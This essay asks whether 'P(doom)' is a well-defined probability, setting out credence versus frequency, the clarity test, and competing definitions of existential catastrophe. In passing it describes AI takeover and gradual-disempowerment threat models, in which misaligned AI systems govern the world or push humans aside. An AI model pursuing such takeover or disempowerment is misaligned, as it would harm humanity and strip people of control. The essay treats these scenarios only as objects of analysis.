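# Is P(doom) a well-defined quantity? Defining existential catastrophe for forecasting

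## What P(doom) is, and what a probability needs in order to be well defined

P(doom) is the probability a person assigns to artificial intelligence causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or another permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. People who work on AI often state the number without defining "doom" or giving a date. Few outsiders noticed until 8 September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher who was leaving Anthropic and had earlier worked at OpenAI, wrote on X that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone "by the end of the decade". Two days later, Fortune (2026) reported that the post had more than 150 million views.

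Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (alignment is the work of getting AI systems to pursue what people intend), publicly agreed with Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans at more than 10% "within the next decade". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* (Nolan, 2026) reports that he also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He rated the risk from existing models as low. The BBC, in a report reproduced in Slashdot's *Anthropic Researcher Believes More Than 10% Chance AI 'Could Kill All Humans'* (2026), noted that he did not specify how AI would cause the extinction.

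Much of the argument that followed was about the number. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), people inside a lab may use 10% as shorthand for enormous uncertainty about an unprecedented technology, but outsiders hear it as they would hear Boeing's head of safety give one-in-ten odds of disaster for the next generation of aircraft. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, objected that a stated probability implies expertise, and that no field has a track record of predicting extinction by AI. Valentine (2026), in *Probability, in public communication, is not just "a report of subjective uncertainty"*, attributed the misunderstanding to habit. Most probabilities that people meet in ordinary life, such as rain forecasts, surgery odds and polls, come from a well-understood procedure, so listeners assume this one does too. A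 client would be angry to learn that a financial adviser had guessed at a 0.05% chance of ruin, even if the guess was sincere.

### Where the term comes from

The programmer Tim Tyler used the expression P(doom) in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a discussion site about rationality and AI. In a 2010 comment, he advised readers interested in "p(DOOM)" not to consult an organisation that raised money by warning of it, meaning the group now known as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah used the term in late 2021, in written conversations that MIRI published. It is unclear whether Shah got it from Tyler, picked it up from colleagues or came up with it himself. The term reached newspapers in 2023, after OpenAI released GPT-4 and well-known scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton began warning publicly about where AI was going.

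Published estimates of P(doom) cover nearly the whole scale. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, cites one safety researcher's estimate of 99.99%, several estimates between 10% and 25%, and the AI scientist Yann LeCun's view that doom is "a lot less likely than a nuclear Holocaust". Cosmos Institute's *Not Even Wrong* remarks that if cardiologists disagreed this much about the same scans, nobody would attribute it to reasonable disagreement over a hard case.

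### Credence and frequency

The word "probability" has two common meanings, and a good deal of the quarrel comes from sliding between them.

One interpretation of probability is long-run frequency. In 1662 the merchant John Graunt used London's parish death records to calculate that about 36 of every 100 children born in the city died before their sixth birthday. This is a claim about London that anyone could check by redoing the sum, and the next year's records could show it to be wrong. A frequency requires a reference class, which is a set of cases similar enough to count together, such as births in London or tosses of a coin.

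The other meaning is credence, a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 to 1. On one standard interpretation, based on betting, someone with a credence of 0.1 in a claim regards ten cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the claim is true. Under the rules of probability, a person's credences in a claim and in its denial must add up to 1, and a claim can't be more probable than something it implies. Credence in extinction therefore can't be higher than credence in "extinction or permanent loss of control". These rules don't determine which credence a person should start with.

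P(doom) can only be a credence, because human extinction happens at most once and nobody has a sample of civilisations that built superintelligence in which to count failures. The explainer *What is "p(doom)"?* likewise says that a person who gives 20% is not reporting that doom occurred in 20% of some set of past cases.

P(doom) is a credence, which isn't a defect by itself. The chance that a given candidate wins next year's election is also a credence, and so is a doctor's estimate for an unusual patient. But such forecasts often come with a record of similar forecasts by the same person, and P(doom) doesn't. When a superforecaster (someone selected for an excellent record on short-range questions) says 17%, the figure is useful because about 17% of theIDs events they give that probability happen. A P(doom) could be a fact about the speaker's state of mind and still carry information about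 the world, although Cosmos Institute concludes that it carries none. A thermometer reading is a fact about the thermometer, and people still learn the temperature from it, provided that the instrument responds to heat. Nobody has measured how well anyone's judgement responds to whatever makes extinction by AI more or less likely. Hinton seems to agree. He gives 10% to 20%, and he told CNN that anybody who offers such a probability is "just making a wild guess".

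### The clarity test

A credence must be about a claim. Ronald Howard, the Stanford engineer who named decision analysis (the formal study of how to choose under uncertainty), had a simple test for whether a question specifies one. A question passes this clarity test if a clairvoyant who knows every fact about the future, but won't guess what the questioner means, could answer it immediately.

"Will the number of living human beings be zero at noon GMT on 8 September 2036?" passes. The clairvoyant looks and counts. (A pedant could ask about frozen embryos. The test comes in degrees, and this question sits near the good end.)

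The question "Will AI have brought about doom by 2036?" fails the clairvoyant test. The clairvoyant can see every person and machine on the planet in 2036 but still has to ask what the questioner means by "doom". Perhaps a few thousand people survive in bunkers, or eight billion live comfortably under systems they can never again overrule, which is usually called disempowerment. More facts wouldn't settle whether either outcome counts as doom, because the clairvoyant already has them all.

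Hubinger's wording does well by this standard. "All humans" is about as precise as such phrases get, and "within the next decade" needs only a start date. The wording is less clear about what counts as AI causing the deaths. If a government had an AI system design a pathogen and then released the pathogen, some people would say that AI killed everyone and others would blame the government.

A question can pass the clairvoyant test even if nobody could ever check the answer, because the test only covers whether the wording is clear. For example, a question about the population in 2036 can be clear even though nobody will be there to record the answer if the population is zero.

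### What the number has to fix

Clear wording takes care of what the number is about. A probability also depends on what the speaker takes for granted and on what the speaker knows. Written out in full it looks like

$$P(D_T \mid A, E)$$

where $D$ is the event, $T$ the time window, $A$ the assumptions about what people will do, and $E$ the evidence. A bare "P(doom) = 10%" leaves a listener to fill in all four, and the coverage of September 2026 shows how differently people do so.

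A well-defined probability needs a clearly specified event. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026) says at the start that he means only extinction caused by AI. He then calculates that cutting the probability by 0.1% saves more than eight million lives in expectation, which works because extinction kills everybody. The calculation would have no clear meaning for permanent disempowerment, which any number of people might survive. Nolan, on the other hand, compares Hubinger's figure with a 10% figure from a 2022 survey of machine learning researchers and calls the two close, although the survey question also counted outcomes short of extinction and gave no deadline.

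The time window slips just as easily. Coxon wrote "by the end of the decade" and Hubinger "within the next decade", which runs to 2036. Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, quotes Hubinger correctly and a few lines later restates the claim as a greater than 10% chance "by 2030". How much difference does it make? Suppose, purely for illustration, that the risk is the same every year. A 10% risk over ten years then gives

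$$1 - 0.9^{\,t/10}$$

over $t$ years. That comes to about 4% by the end of 2030 and 65% over a century. The restated version more than doubles the risk for the years up to 2030. And someone who reads an undated P(doom) as "this century" will hear something very different from someone who has five years in mind, though both may nod at the same number.

Assumptions about conduct are harder to spot. Maxwell (2026), in *Anthropic Researcher Says There’s 10% Chance of AI Killing ‘All Humans’*, reports the 10% as the chance "without proper safeguards", a condition absent from Hubinger's quoted sentence. If a speaker thinks proper safeguards are as likely as not and would remove the danger entirely, then 10% without safeguards is 5% overall, while 10% overall means 20% without safeguards. Lists of P(doom) figures mix conditional and overall probabilities. The computer scientist Geoffrey Irving gave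 50% in October 2026 on the condition that somebody builds superintelligence. His figure isn't directly comparable with Hubinger's 10%, because Hubinger stated no such condition and his number has to allow for the possibility that nobody builds it in time.

A probability depends on the evidence behind it, which can include other people's opinions. In 2024 Hinton put his P(doom) above 50% on his own independent impression, and at 10% to 20% after taking account of colleagues who worry less. Both are honest credences, but they rest on different evidence. Anyone averaging expert views should ask for the first kind, because averaging the second counts the same opinions twice, since each expert has already factored in the others' views.

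### Five complaints

A speaker who specifies all four has a much better number than most in circulation. Whether that number is well defined depends on the objection, because critics who call P(doom) ill-defined mean at least five different things and often conflate them.

1. The event is vague. Some people mean literal extinction by "doom", as Scribner notes, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. In the usual vocabulary, which Grey and Segerie (2025), in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, follow, a disaster counts as existential only if humanity can never recover its full potential, and "full potential" is itself not something that a clairvoyant could read off.
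2. No outcome could score the forecast. The psychologist Philip Tetlock cured much vague punditry by tying each forecast to an objective measure, setting a deadline and waiting. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, observes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" when the forecast is the death of everyone. There is trouble in the happy case as well: if all goes well, a person who said 30% can point to the other 70%.
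3. The evidence fixes no number. *Unprecedented Catastrophes Have Non-Canonical Probabilities*, an essay of February 2026, argues that two ideal reasoners can start from different frameworks, each of which makes different predictions look simple, and that the data now available cannot decide between them. In a comment under the essay, one reader answered that people who had never seen a giant meteor strike could still work out a great deal about one from physics and geology, and that the present world holds plenty of evidence about AI in the same way.
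4. Some outcomes cannot yet be described. Harford retells a story about planners at a mainframe computer company, who forecast world demand for computing power in millions of instructions per second. The forecast might have been perfectly accurate. They had not thought seriously about what form the computing would take, and much of it would go into laptops and game consoles.
5. The answer depends on our choices. A probability suits a spectator. The people who decide whether to build a system, or whether to regulate it, are in a different position, because their decision is part of what the forecast is about.

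Solving one of these problems does not solve the others. Defining doom as "no living humans at noon on 8 September 2036" removes the vagueness but does not make the forecast easier to score. A question can also be clear and easy to score while the evidence stays thin. Tetlock is now part of a project, the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, in which AI systems forecast the chance of AI disasters of various sizes, down to the loss of a thousand lives. Once the deadline for a loss of that size has passed, people can look up whether it happened, but today two careful analysts might still defend 1% and 10%. The mainframe planners were forecasting a clear, measurable quantity, but even a perfect forecast of it would not have told them what kind of machine people would buy. The chance that a dam bursts next year may be clear, checkable and backed by good engineering records, but it still depends on whether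 the owner pays for repairs.

Defenders of P(doom) can fairly answer the charge of vagueness by saying that "I'm worried about AI" is vaguer still, and that a speaker can always add a sentence defining "doom". They can also point to cases where the definition is plainly not the main problem. When the physicist Max Tegmark debated the policy writer Dean Ball, Tegmark put his P(doom) above 90% and Ball put his below 0.1%. Different definitions of "doom" may explain some of that gap, but the estimates differ by a factor of more than nine hundred, and the two would very probably still have been far apart if they had first agreed on a definition that passed Howard's clairvoyant test.

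## What counts as doom

Many people would give a very different number if someone changed the definition of "doom", and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano has shown by how much in his own case. He had quoted a few figures on a podcast and seen people misinterpret them, so in 2023 he published separate numbers for several things that "doom" might mean:

- 22% for an AI takeover, in which AI systems that neither share human values nor care much about helping people end up governing the world. (Systems that humans build account for 15 points, and smarter systems that AI builds later for the other 7.)
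- 20% for most humans dying within ten years of the arrival of AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. Takeover accounts for 11 points, and other causes, such as more destructive wars, for 9.
- 46% for humanity having irreversibly messed up its future within the same ten years.

Christiano got the last figure by adding the 22% for takeover, the 9% for mass death from other causes, and 15% for other ways of going wrong, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments that nobody can undo. None of his numbers is the probability of extinction, since a takeover as he defined it needn't kill anyone and by "most humans" he meant more than half.

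Christiano warned readers to treat his figures as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 33% one day and 66% another, a factor of two for the same question. His 46% for an irreversibly bad future is about four times his 11% for a takeover that kills most people, and that difference comes entirely from the choice of question. One reader replied that he had thought Christiano's number for a ruined future was closer to 20% than to 50%.

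Another reader compared numbers with Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of Ethereum. Buterin had put P(doom) at about 12% and extinction by 2050 at at least 9%, while the reader put them at 60% and 10%. Their P(doom) estimates differ by a factor of five, even though they nearly agree on extinction by 2050. Part of the gap between the reader's two figures comes from the deadline, since doom could come after 2050. The rest must come from futures in which people survive but which the reader still counts as doom.

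If every outcome that counts as doom on a narrow definition also counts on a broad one, then

$$P(\text{broad}) - P(\text{narrow}) = P(\text{outcomes that only the broad definition includes}).$$

Christiano's probability of an "irreversibly bad" future is 26 percentage points higher than his probability that "most humans die". The choice of definition matters little to someone who expects either extinction or a very good future, because they give the outcomes in between almost no probability. Some people hold this view, arguing that a powerless humanity standing in the way of something powerful would be in an unstable position and would soon end up dead. Whether they are right depends on how AI would behave. Christiano disagrees with them because he thinks AI systems might well care about humans a little, enough to leave people alive.

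### The published definitions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the concept of existential risk. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) applied the term to risks that could wipe out the intelligent life that began on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) reworded the definition to cover risks that threaten to bring about the "premature extinction" of that life, or to destroy, permanently and drastically, its potential for "desirable" development in the future.

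Bostrom specifies "premature" extinction because everything dies eventually. For him, extinction is premature if it comes before technological maturity, the point at which a civilisation has about as much productive capacity and control over nature as is feasible. The word "desirable" is more troublesome. Besides extinction, Bostrom lists three classes of existential risk: permanent stagnation, in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity; flawed realization, in which it reaches maturity in a "dismally and irremediably flawed" way; and subsequent ruination, in which it reaches maturity in good order but then ruins its prospects. He says that extinction and stagnation have purely descriptive criteria, while the other two require a value judgement.

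The philosopher Toby Ord's definition of an existential catastrophe is shorter than Bostrom's: "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". Convergence Analysis' *Clarifying existential risks and existential catastrophes* quotes both. Ord deliberately leaves the threshold vague, though he says that the greater part of the potential must be gone and very little remain. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, sorts the cases by what humanity gets locked into: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?* quotes him as saying that the word "humanity" is not supposed to exclude the value of successors to *Homo sapiens*.

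The word "permanent" is hard to apply when escape is unlikely but possible. Cotton-Barratt and Ord (2015), in *Existential Risk and Existential Hope*, imagine a totalitarian regime that takes over the Earth and leaves humanity only a slight chance of ever escaping. This seems to be an existential catastrophe, because it is just the sort of event that people who worry about such catastrophes want to prevent. But if humanity does escape, the loss wasn't permanent. They therefore define an existential catastrophe as "an event which causes the loss of a large fraction of expected value". Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible futures, each multiplied by its probability. On this definition, the takeover counts as soon as it happens. If the regime later closes the last way out, that is a second existential catastrophe. If people escape instead, that is a "eucatastrophe", a word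 they borrow from Tolkien for a sudden turn for the better.

The fullest treatment comes from the Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves. Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, prefers to speak of an event bringing about "the permanent loss of a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". In symbols, leaving aside the permanence, an event $C$ qualifies if

$$E[V] - E[V \mid\mid C] > \alpha\,\big(E[V] - E[V \mid\mid X]\big).$$

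Here $E[V]$ is the expected value of the future as things stand, $E[V \mid\mid C]$ is what it would be if $C$ happened, and $X$ is the immediate but painless extinction of humanity. The fraction $\alpha$ could be 90%, and Greaves thinks 50% would be reasonable too. The event must lower the expected value of the future by at least a large part of the amount that extinction would.

Greaves uses double bars, rather than the single bar of ordinary conditional probability, to compare futures by what $C$ would cause while holding fixed whatever $C$ would merely reveal. Suppose a dictatorship has taken over the world and only its inner circle knows that nobody can ever overthrow it. If everyone else found out, an ordinary conditional calculation would show a large drop in expected value, and the discovery would itself count as an existential catastrophe, even though it changed only what people know.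 Similarly, a proof that nobody can align superintelligence might be terrible news without itself being doom.

Greaves also argues that "potential", once made precise, amounts to expected value. If potential means the best future still possible, a dictatorship with a 1% chance of escape has destroyed none of it. If it means how well things would go with humanity acting as well as it can, the calculation leaves out dictatorships, because they prevent humanity from acting well. The remaining option is to average the value of possible futures, weighted by their probability.

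Many people use "existential risk" in a simpler sense. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* contrasts Bostrom's usage with that of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, whose website described an existential risk as one that threatens the existence of our entire species.

### A moral theory and a baseline

Two people can agree on everything that happens and still disagree on whether it was doom. In one possible future, AI systems rule kindly and permanently but never let anyone leave Earth, where a billion people at a time live good lives for a billion years. Bostrom calculates that this amounts to at least $10^{16}$ lives, or about $10^{18}$ years of life. He also estimates that the reachable universe could support at least $10^{34}$ years of biological human life. To someone who adds up welfare across all places and times, humanity has kept one part in $10^{16}$ of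 what it could have had. Even if people had only a 1% chance of settling the stars, they have kept one part in $10^{14}$ of what they could expect. On that view, kind AI rule is barely distinguishable from extinction. Someone who cares about the people now alive and the comfort of their descendants may feel that nothing has gone wrong.

Bostrom's papers show how much the choice of moral theory can affect what counts as an existential catastrophe. In 2002 he pointed out that if "desirable" refers especially to people already alive, even a smooth transition to an advanced posthuman civilisation eighty years in the future would be a major existential risk, since almost everyone already alive would die before it arrived, setting aside life extension and cryonics. In the 2013 paper, where a life has the same value whenever someone lives it, he calls a delay of several million years "brief".

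Using extinction as the benchmark also requires ethical assumptions. Some views in population ethics give little or no weight to people who will never exist, some give much more weight to preventing suffering than to creating happiness, and some people think other animals would be better off without us. On any of these views, extinction might not be very bad. If the loss from extinction is zero, the right-hand side of Greaves's formula is also zero, so any event that lowers expected value at all would count as an existential catastrophe, even a permanent but slight worsening of the tax code. Greaves recognizes this problem and says that people with such views need a different benchmark.

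A definition based on expected value also depends on what people expected beforehand, which is awkward if the aim is to define the event whose probability is P(doom). Suppose two people both value extinction at 0, the best future at 100, and comfortable life under AI rule at 40. One is an optimist who currently puts the expected value of the future at 90. AI rule would reduce that to 40, a loss of 56%, so with $\alpha$ at one half she must call it an existential catastrophe. The other thinks extinction has a 90% chance and the best future 10%, so his expected value is 10. AI rule would quadruple that, and he would have to call it a eucatastrophe. They classify the same event in opposite ways, despite sharing the same values, because he started with a higher P(extinction).

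Greaves can avoid this particular result because she uses the probabilities that the available evidence supports, regardless of what anyone believes. That helps if the evidence supports a single number, which critics of P(doom) deny.

A commenter in the online discussion of *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* complained that the expected-value definition "just transfers all the burden onto the word 'value'", which is opaque. Cotton-Barratt and Ord more or less concede this. They say the word refers to whatever we care about and want in the world, and that "desirable" played the same role in Bostrom's definition. *Democratising Risk* makes the sharper criticism that abstract and ambiguous definitions hide the moral assumptions of the people who wrote them, and it proposes separating the study of catastrophe and extinction from the ethics of human existence. That seems feasible for extinction,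 since a biologist can study how a species dies out without deciding whether it should. It's much harder for dystopia, because whether a stable, wealthy society counts as a dystopia depends entirely on somebody's view of what is bad about it.

### Six hard cases

The table applies three kinds of definition to the same outcomes. The lost-potential column follows Bostrom and Ord, and the expected-value column follows Cotton-Barratt and Ord, whose definition is close to Greaves's.

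| Outcome | No *Homo sapiens* left | Permanent loss of most potential | Large loss of expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| A few thousand survivors | No | Only if their descendants never rebuild | Yes, if rebuilding looks unlikely at the time |
| Comfortable life under permanent AI rule | No | Depends on the value of self-rule and of space | Depends on the same things, and on prior expectations |
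| Slow loss of influence with no single event | No | Yes, if little is left and nobody can reverse it | Only if the whole process counts as one event |
| Willing replacement by digital successors | Yes | No, if the successors' lives are worth enough | No, on the same condition |
| Stable human dictatorship built on AI | No | Yes, if escape is impossible | Yes, even with a slim chance of escape |
| Collapse, then recovery after a thousand years | No | No | Yes, if recovery looked unlikely at the time |

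No row has the same entry in every column. The case where a few thousand people survive divides people most by temperament. Bostrom quotes the philosopher Derek Parfit, who compared peace, a war that kills 99% of humanity, and a war that kills everyone. Most people think the larger difference is between peace and the 99% war. Parfit thought it was between 99% and 100%, because the surviving 1% could still produce the rest of human history. Someone who shares Parfit's view won't count the case as doom if the survivors have a decent chance of rebuilding, and Bostrom thinks civilisation would probably rebuild even after a complete collapse. To most people, the death of more than eight billion human beings is doom even if the survivors' descendants rebuild.

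Replacing humans with digital successors could count as extinction without being an existential catastrophe, even though extinction is usually the stricter test. If the last humans upload themselves or hand over to artificial children they admire, Hubinger's phrase "all humans" would cover the result, assuming the biological humans die. Yet Bostrom holds that a change of this kind "need not be in any sense a catastrophe", and that permanently ruling it out might be one. The judgement depends largely on whether the successors feel anything. Bostrom uses a rich civilisation of machines without consciousness as his example of a future that fails to put its technology to good use. Ord describes much the same world as a dystopia that people enter gladly. Greaves adds that even unfeeling machines might do no existential harm if they went on to create great numbers of other beings with good lives.

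In the dictatorship and collapse cases, the definitions differ on when an event can be classified. If an existential catastrophe must be permanent, classification depends on the rest of history, so a collapse that looks final for nine hundred years was not an existential catastrophe if recovery follows. The expected-value definition can be applied on the day of the event, but the result depends on what the evidence available then implies about what happens afterwards, so P(doom) becomes a probability about a future probability.

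Nobody has a good sample of what people mean by doom in practice. An informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good, asked readers for the mildest scenario they would still call doom. The choices ranged from a catastrophe of suffering, through extinction and a thousand people kept in a space station forever, to a world in which everyone grows richer but inequality rises. Of the 21 people who answered, about 80% did not count disempowerment as doom. One commenter disagreed, saying it would be doom if an AI took control without bloodshed and stopped humans from settling space, even if it otherwise interfered little and welfare rose rapidly, because so much of the long-term future would be wasted. A small, self-selected sample can't establish what the term means, but this one shows that even people who use it regularly disagree about whether losing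 control of the future is enough. One participant estimated that, if AI reaches human level across the board, there is a 15% chance of a catastrophe with mass loss of life and a 60% chance of disempowerment without one.

### Doom without an event

Most of these definitions refer to "an event", but some of the most discussed routes to disaster don't contain one. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes decisive from accumulative existential risk. A decisive catastrophe is abrupt and overwhelming, such as a takeover by a superintelligent system. In an accumulative one, many smaller harms from AI, such as manipulation, insecure computer systems, mass surveillance and economic disruption, reinforce each other and weaken society until it collapses permanently after a shock it could once have absorbed. A P(doom) estimate based only on a takeover omits this accumulative risk.

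In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe how an existential catastrophe could happen without a sudden shock. Governments, markets and cultures serve people fairly well partly because they need people to work, fight, pay taxes and take part. If AI can fill all these roles at lower cost, institutions will no longer need people and will face much less pressure to look after human interests. Each replacement makes sense to whoever makes it. The process could end in poverty or death, or it could leave people comfortable but with no say in how society is run.

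*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario of this type that ends in near-extinction. Robots become common, then popular, and then gain legal rights. They eventually outnumber human workers and voters. Farmland becomes worth more for solar panels than for crops, food runs short, and most of the remaining humans starve, although nobody set out to kill them.

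Critch and Tsimerman sort all such futures by whether the killing was unintentional or was intended by a state, an institution, an individual or an AI system. Each scenario goes in the first of these five categories that fits it, so the categories cover everything without overlapping. If a government releases a pathogen designed by AI, for example, the scenario goes only under states. An attack meant to kill only some people still counts as intentional if it kills nearly everyone.

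P(doom) figures vary with the causes a speaker includes. One forum author uses the term for misaligned AI killing or disempowering everyone, and puts the probability at 2.6%. The author adds perhaps 8% for other ways AI might cause extinction or permanent disempowerment. Including those makes the figure about four times as large.

The classification is useful for distinguishing causes, but it covers only one outcome, the killing of all or almost all humans. That includes the scenario with a few thousand survivors and excludes the one in which humans live comfortably under AI rule. It also excludes extinction through falling birth rates, which could happen if AI companions were so agreeable that people stopped having children. Critch and Tsimerman apologise for this omission in case it is a mistake.

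In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (October 2026), Sienicki and Sienicki define existential catastrophe by three possible outcomes: human extinction, irreversible collapse of civilisation, and permanent human disempowerment. In the third, people lose any meaningful influence over the long-term course of civilisation and have no realistic way to regain it. Comfortable AI rule therefore counts as a catastrophe, since people can be disempowered while surviving and prospering materially.

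Each endpoint needs its own argument. Someone who argues that AI could cause extinction, and not just a terrible war, must explain why no one would survive and adapt, even though humans are spread over the planet in very different circumstances. Showing that people have delegated a great deal to machines doesn't establish disempowerment, because they may still be able to revoke the arrangement. Sienicki and Sienicki offer no probabilities for the endpoints. Anyone who does can't simply add them, because the endpoints can overlap. Someone who gives 5% to extinction, 5% to collapse and 20% to disempowerment has a total P(doom) between 20% and 30%, depending on how much the three overlap.

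Slow routes also make it hard to say when doom happens. Ord dates a catastrophe with delayed effects to the point of no return. Under that rule, doom could arrive in 2034 while everyone is alive, employed and unaware of it, and a forecast of doom "by 2036" would have come true. Gradual losses are also a problem for the expected-value definition. If each of many small concessions to AI lowers the expected value of the future by 1%, no single one is a large loss, but after 69 of them half the value is gone. Greaves considers a version that handles this by comparing expected value at the beginning and end of a period, without requiring a particular event in between. But it relies on objective chances, and she finds it hard to say whether these should be the chances that a political scientist, a biologist or a physicist would recognise.

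### Stating a definition when asked

Isaac King has urged people who worry about AI to stop using the term P(doom). He says speakers use it for different events with very different probabilities, and some include nuclear war and climate change. He also thinks it puts off outsiders and has become a way to signal group membership, which makes honest discussion harder. He would describe the exact class of events to listeners who understand probability and use ordinary words such as "risky" with everyone else.

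A defender of P(doom) can accept the advice and still use the number, since a speaker can define "doom" when asked. One reader of King's argument passed on a remark by Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety, that without a number people usually argue over yes or no, and that this is worse.

Christiano's post is a fair test of this reply, since he is a careful speaker who set out to be clear. Even so, one reader asked whether "dying" meant literally everyone, and Christiano explained that he meant more than half. Another noticed that the 11% for deaths from takeover had an unstated ten-year limit. Dividing 11% by 22% therefore doesn't give the chance that a takeover eventually kills most people, because some takeovers might do so later. Both problems had short answers, which supports the reply so far.

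However, this reply works only if the forecaster is available to ask. A reader of a list of P(doom) figures can't question the people on it, and no single definition applies to an average of their numbers. The stated definition must also be precise enough to determine which outcomes count as doom. "Permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential" is a stated definition, but it fails Howard's clarity test.

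One remedy, which Greaves describes, is to replace the evaluative words in a definition with a plain description of the cases that seem to matter. For example, "an irremediably flawed future" might become "no group of humans can overrule or switch off the AI systems that control the world's armies and food supply, and this remains so for a hundred years". The clairvoyant could tell whether that had happened. Forecasting tournaments do the same when they set a threshold for deaths. But every such description is narrower than the idea it replaces, and people with different values will think it picks out the wrong cases. Cotton-Barratt and Ord, who wrote the expected-value definition, themselves advise people to say "extinction risk" whenever they mean extinction.

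Christiano's numbers differ in how well they meet the test. His 20% for the deaths of most humans is nearly clear already. With a sharper definition of "powerful AI" to fix when the ten-year period starts, somebody could count the deaths. His 22% for takeover needs more clarification, because people would have to agree on what it means for AI systems to govern. His 46% for an irreversibly bad future depends on his values, because he couldn't specify which futures it includes without saying which ones he thinks are bad. A listener with other values could understand him perfectly and still want a different number for the same beliefs about what AI will do.

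## Whether a vague event can have a probability

A ticket that pays a dollar in the event of "doom" has no agreed payout if humanity ends up comfortable and permanently powerless. We can still put bounds on the ticket's value, and so on the probability of doom. Everyone agrees that the violent death of every human being would be doom, so the ticket is worth at least as much as one that pays only in that event. Everyone also agrees that a free and flourishing civilisation wouldn't be doom, so the ticket is worth no more than one that pays in every other event. It is harder to decide how to treat the outcomes in between.

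### Vagueness and ambiguity

An ambiguous word has several meanings. A vague word has borderline cases, where no investigation could settle whether the word applies. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Vagueness* illustrates both with "child", which can mean somebody's offspring or a young person. A speaker can clear up the ambiguity by saying which she meant. She can't do the same for a borderline case of "young person". If she announces that a child is anyone under eighteen, she has introduced a sharper term, and she isn't reporting what the word meant all along. (In its broadest sense, as Égré (2026), in *Vagueness*, notes, the word also covers plain uncertainty, such as a vague memory of a trip. That is a separate matter.)

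"Doom" is both ambiguous and vague. It can mean extinction, the loss of humanity's potential or the loss of control over the future, and a speaker can resolve the ambiguity by picking one. But if she picks the loss of potential, it is still vague which losses count as "drastic" and "permanent". Extinction is much less vague, but it also has borderline cases. A commenter on *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, an essay that argues for truth-values between true and false, asks whether humanity counts as extinct if genetic engineering has turned our descendants into a different species.

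The two problems call for different reactions. A forecaster who puts the probability of doom at 20% and finds that a colleague uses the word only for extinction has learnt nothing about AI. She can keep her number and add a clause explaining what she means by doom. If she instead realises that the future she thinks most likely is a borderline case under her own definition, she has reason to be less confident in calling it doom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy draws this contrast for words in general.

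### One invented forecast

Suppose a forecaster sorts the future into six outcomes that don't overlap. The figures are invented. "Extinction" excludes willing replacement, which has its own row. The last column gives how true she thinks it would be to call each outcome doom.

| Outcome | Probability | Strict reading | Broad reading | Degree of truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 4% | Doom | Doom | 1 |
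| A remnant of survivors | 3% | Not doom | Doom | 0.9 |
| Comfortable disempowerment | 13% | Not doom | Doom | 0.6 |
| Willing replacement by digital successors | 10% | Not doom | Doom | 0.3 |
| A recoverable disaster | 10% | Not doom | Not doom | 0 |
| A good future | 60% | Not doom | Not doom | 0 |

A forecaster's P(doom) is 4% on the strict reading and 30% on the broad one. What should she say if she means "doom" in its ordinary, vague sense?

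Bradley's *Vague Chance?* poses the same problem with an urn of seventy marbles. Ten are clearly red, twenty are clearly orange, and forty are borderline cases of both. The draw is fair and all the relevant facts are known, yet the chance of drawing a red marble has no obvious value. It is at least one seventh and at most five sevenths. In the forecaster's table, extinction corresponds to the clearly red marbles, and the next three rows, which total 26%, correspond to the borderline ones.

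### Degrees of truth

The philosopher Nicholas Smith holds that truth comes in degrees, and that a person's credence in a vague claim should be its expected degree of truth. If $P(o)$ is the probability of an outcome and $t(o)$ is the degree to which "doom" is true of it, then

$$C(\text{doom}) = \sum_o P(o)\,t(o).$$

If each borderline marble is red to degree one half, the chance of red is three sevenths. For the forecaster, the sum is

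$$0.04 \times 1 + 0.03 \times 0.9 + 0.13 \times 0.6 + 0.10 \times 0.3 = 0.175.$$

So she can say 17.5%, and she gives "not doom" the other 82.5%, as the ordinary rules of probability require.

Problems arise when the forecaster combines claims. On Smith's rule, "A or B" is as true as the truer of the two claims, and "A and B" is as true as the less true one. Bradley points out that this gives "red or orange" a chance of only five sevenths, though every marble in the urn is one or the other, and gives "red and orange" a chance of two sevenths. By the same arithmetic, the forecaster must be 91.5% confident that the future will be either doom or not doom, and 8.5% confident that it will be both. Smith's partial answer is that people's intuitions differ about whether a borderline marble is definitely "red or orange", but this seems less convincing as a defense of 8.5% confidence in a contradiction.

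A single figure also leaves out information that matters for decisions. *Uncertainty, Vagueness, and Rational Decision*, a reply to Smith, argues that two rational people with the same preferences and the same overall degree of belief can decide differently. Suppose one person gives extinction a probability of 17.5% and a good future the rest, while another gives extinction no chance, comfortable disempowerment about 29%, and a good future the rest. Both have a P(doom) of 17.5% by Smith's formula, but only the first has a reason to pay for a shelter that would keep a few thousand people alive.

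Nobody has a procedure for measuring how true it is that comfortable disempowerment is doom, so it is unclear where the 0.6 comes from. At 0.4 the total would be 14.9%, and at 0.8 it would be 20.1%. Most people would probably choose the figure by asking themselves how bad the outcome is. The 17.5% would then be something like the expected share of the future's value that humanity will lose, which may be well worth knowing but is not the probability of an event.

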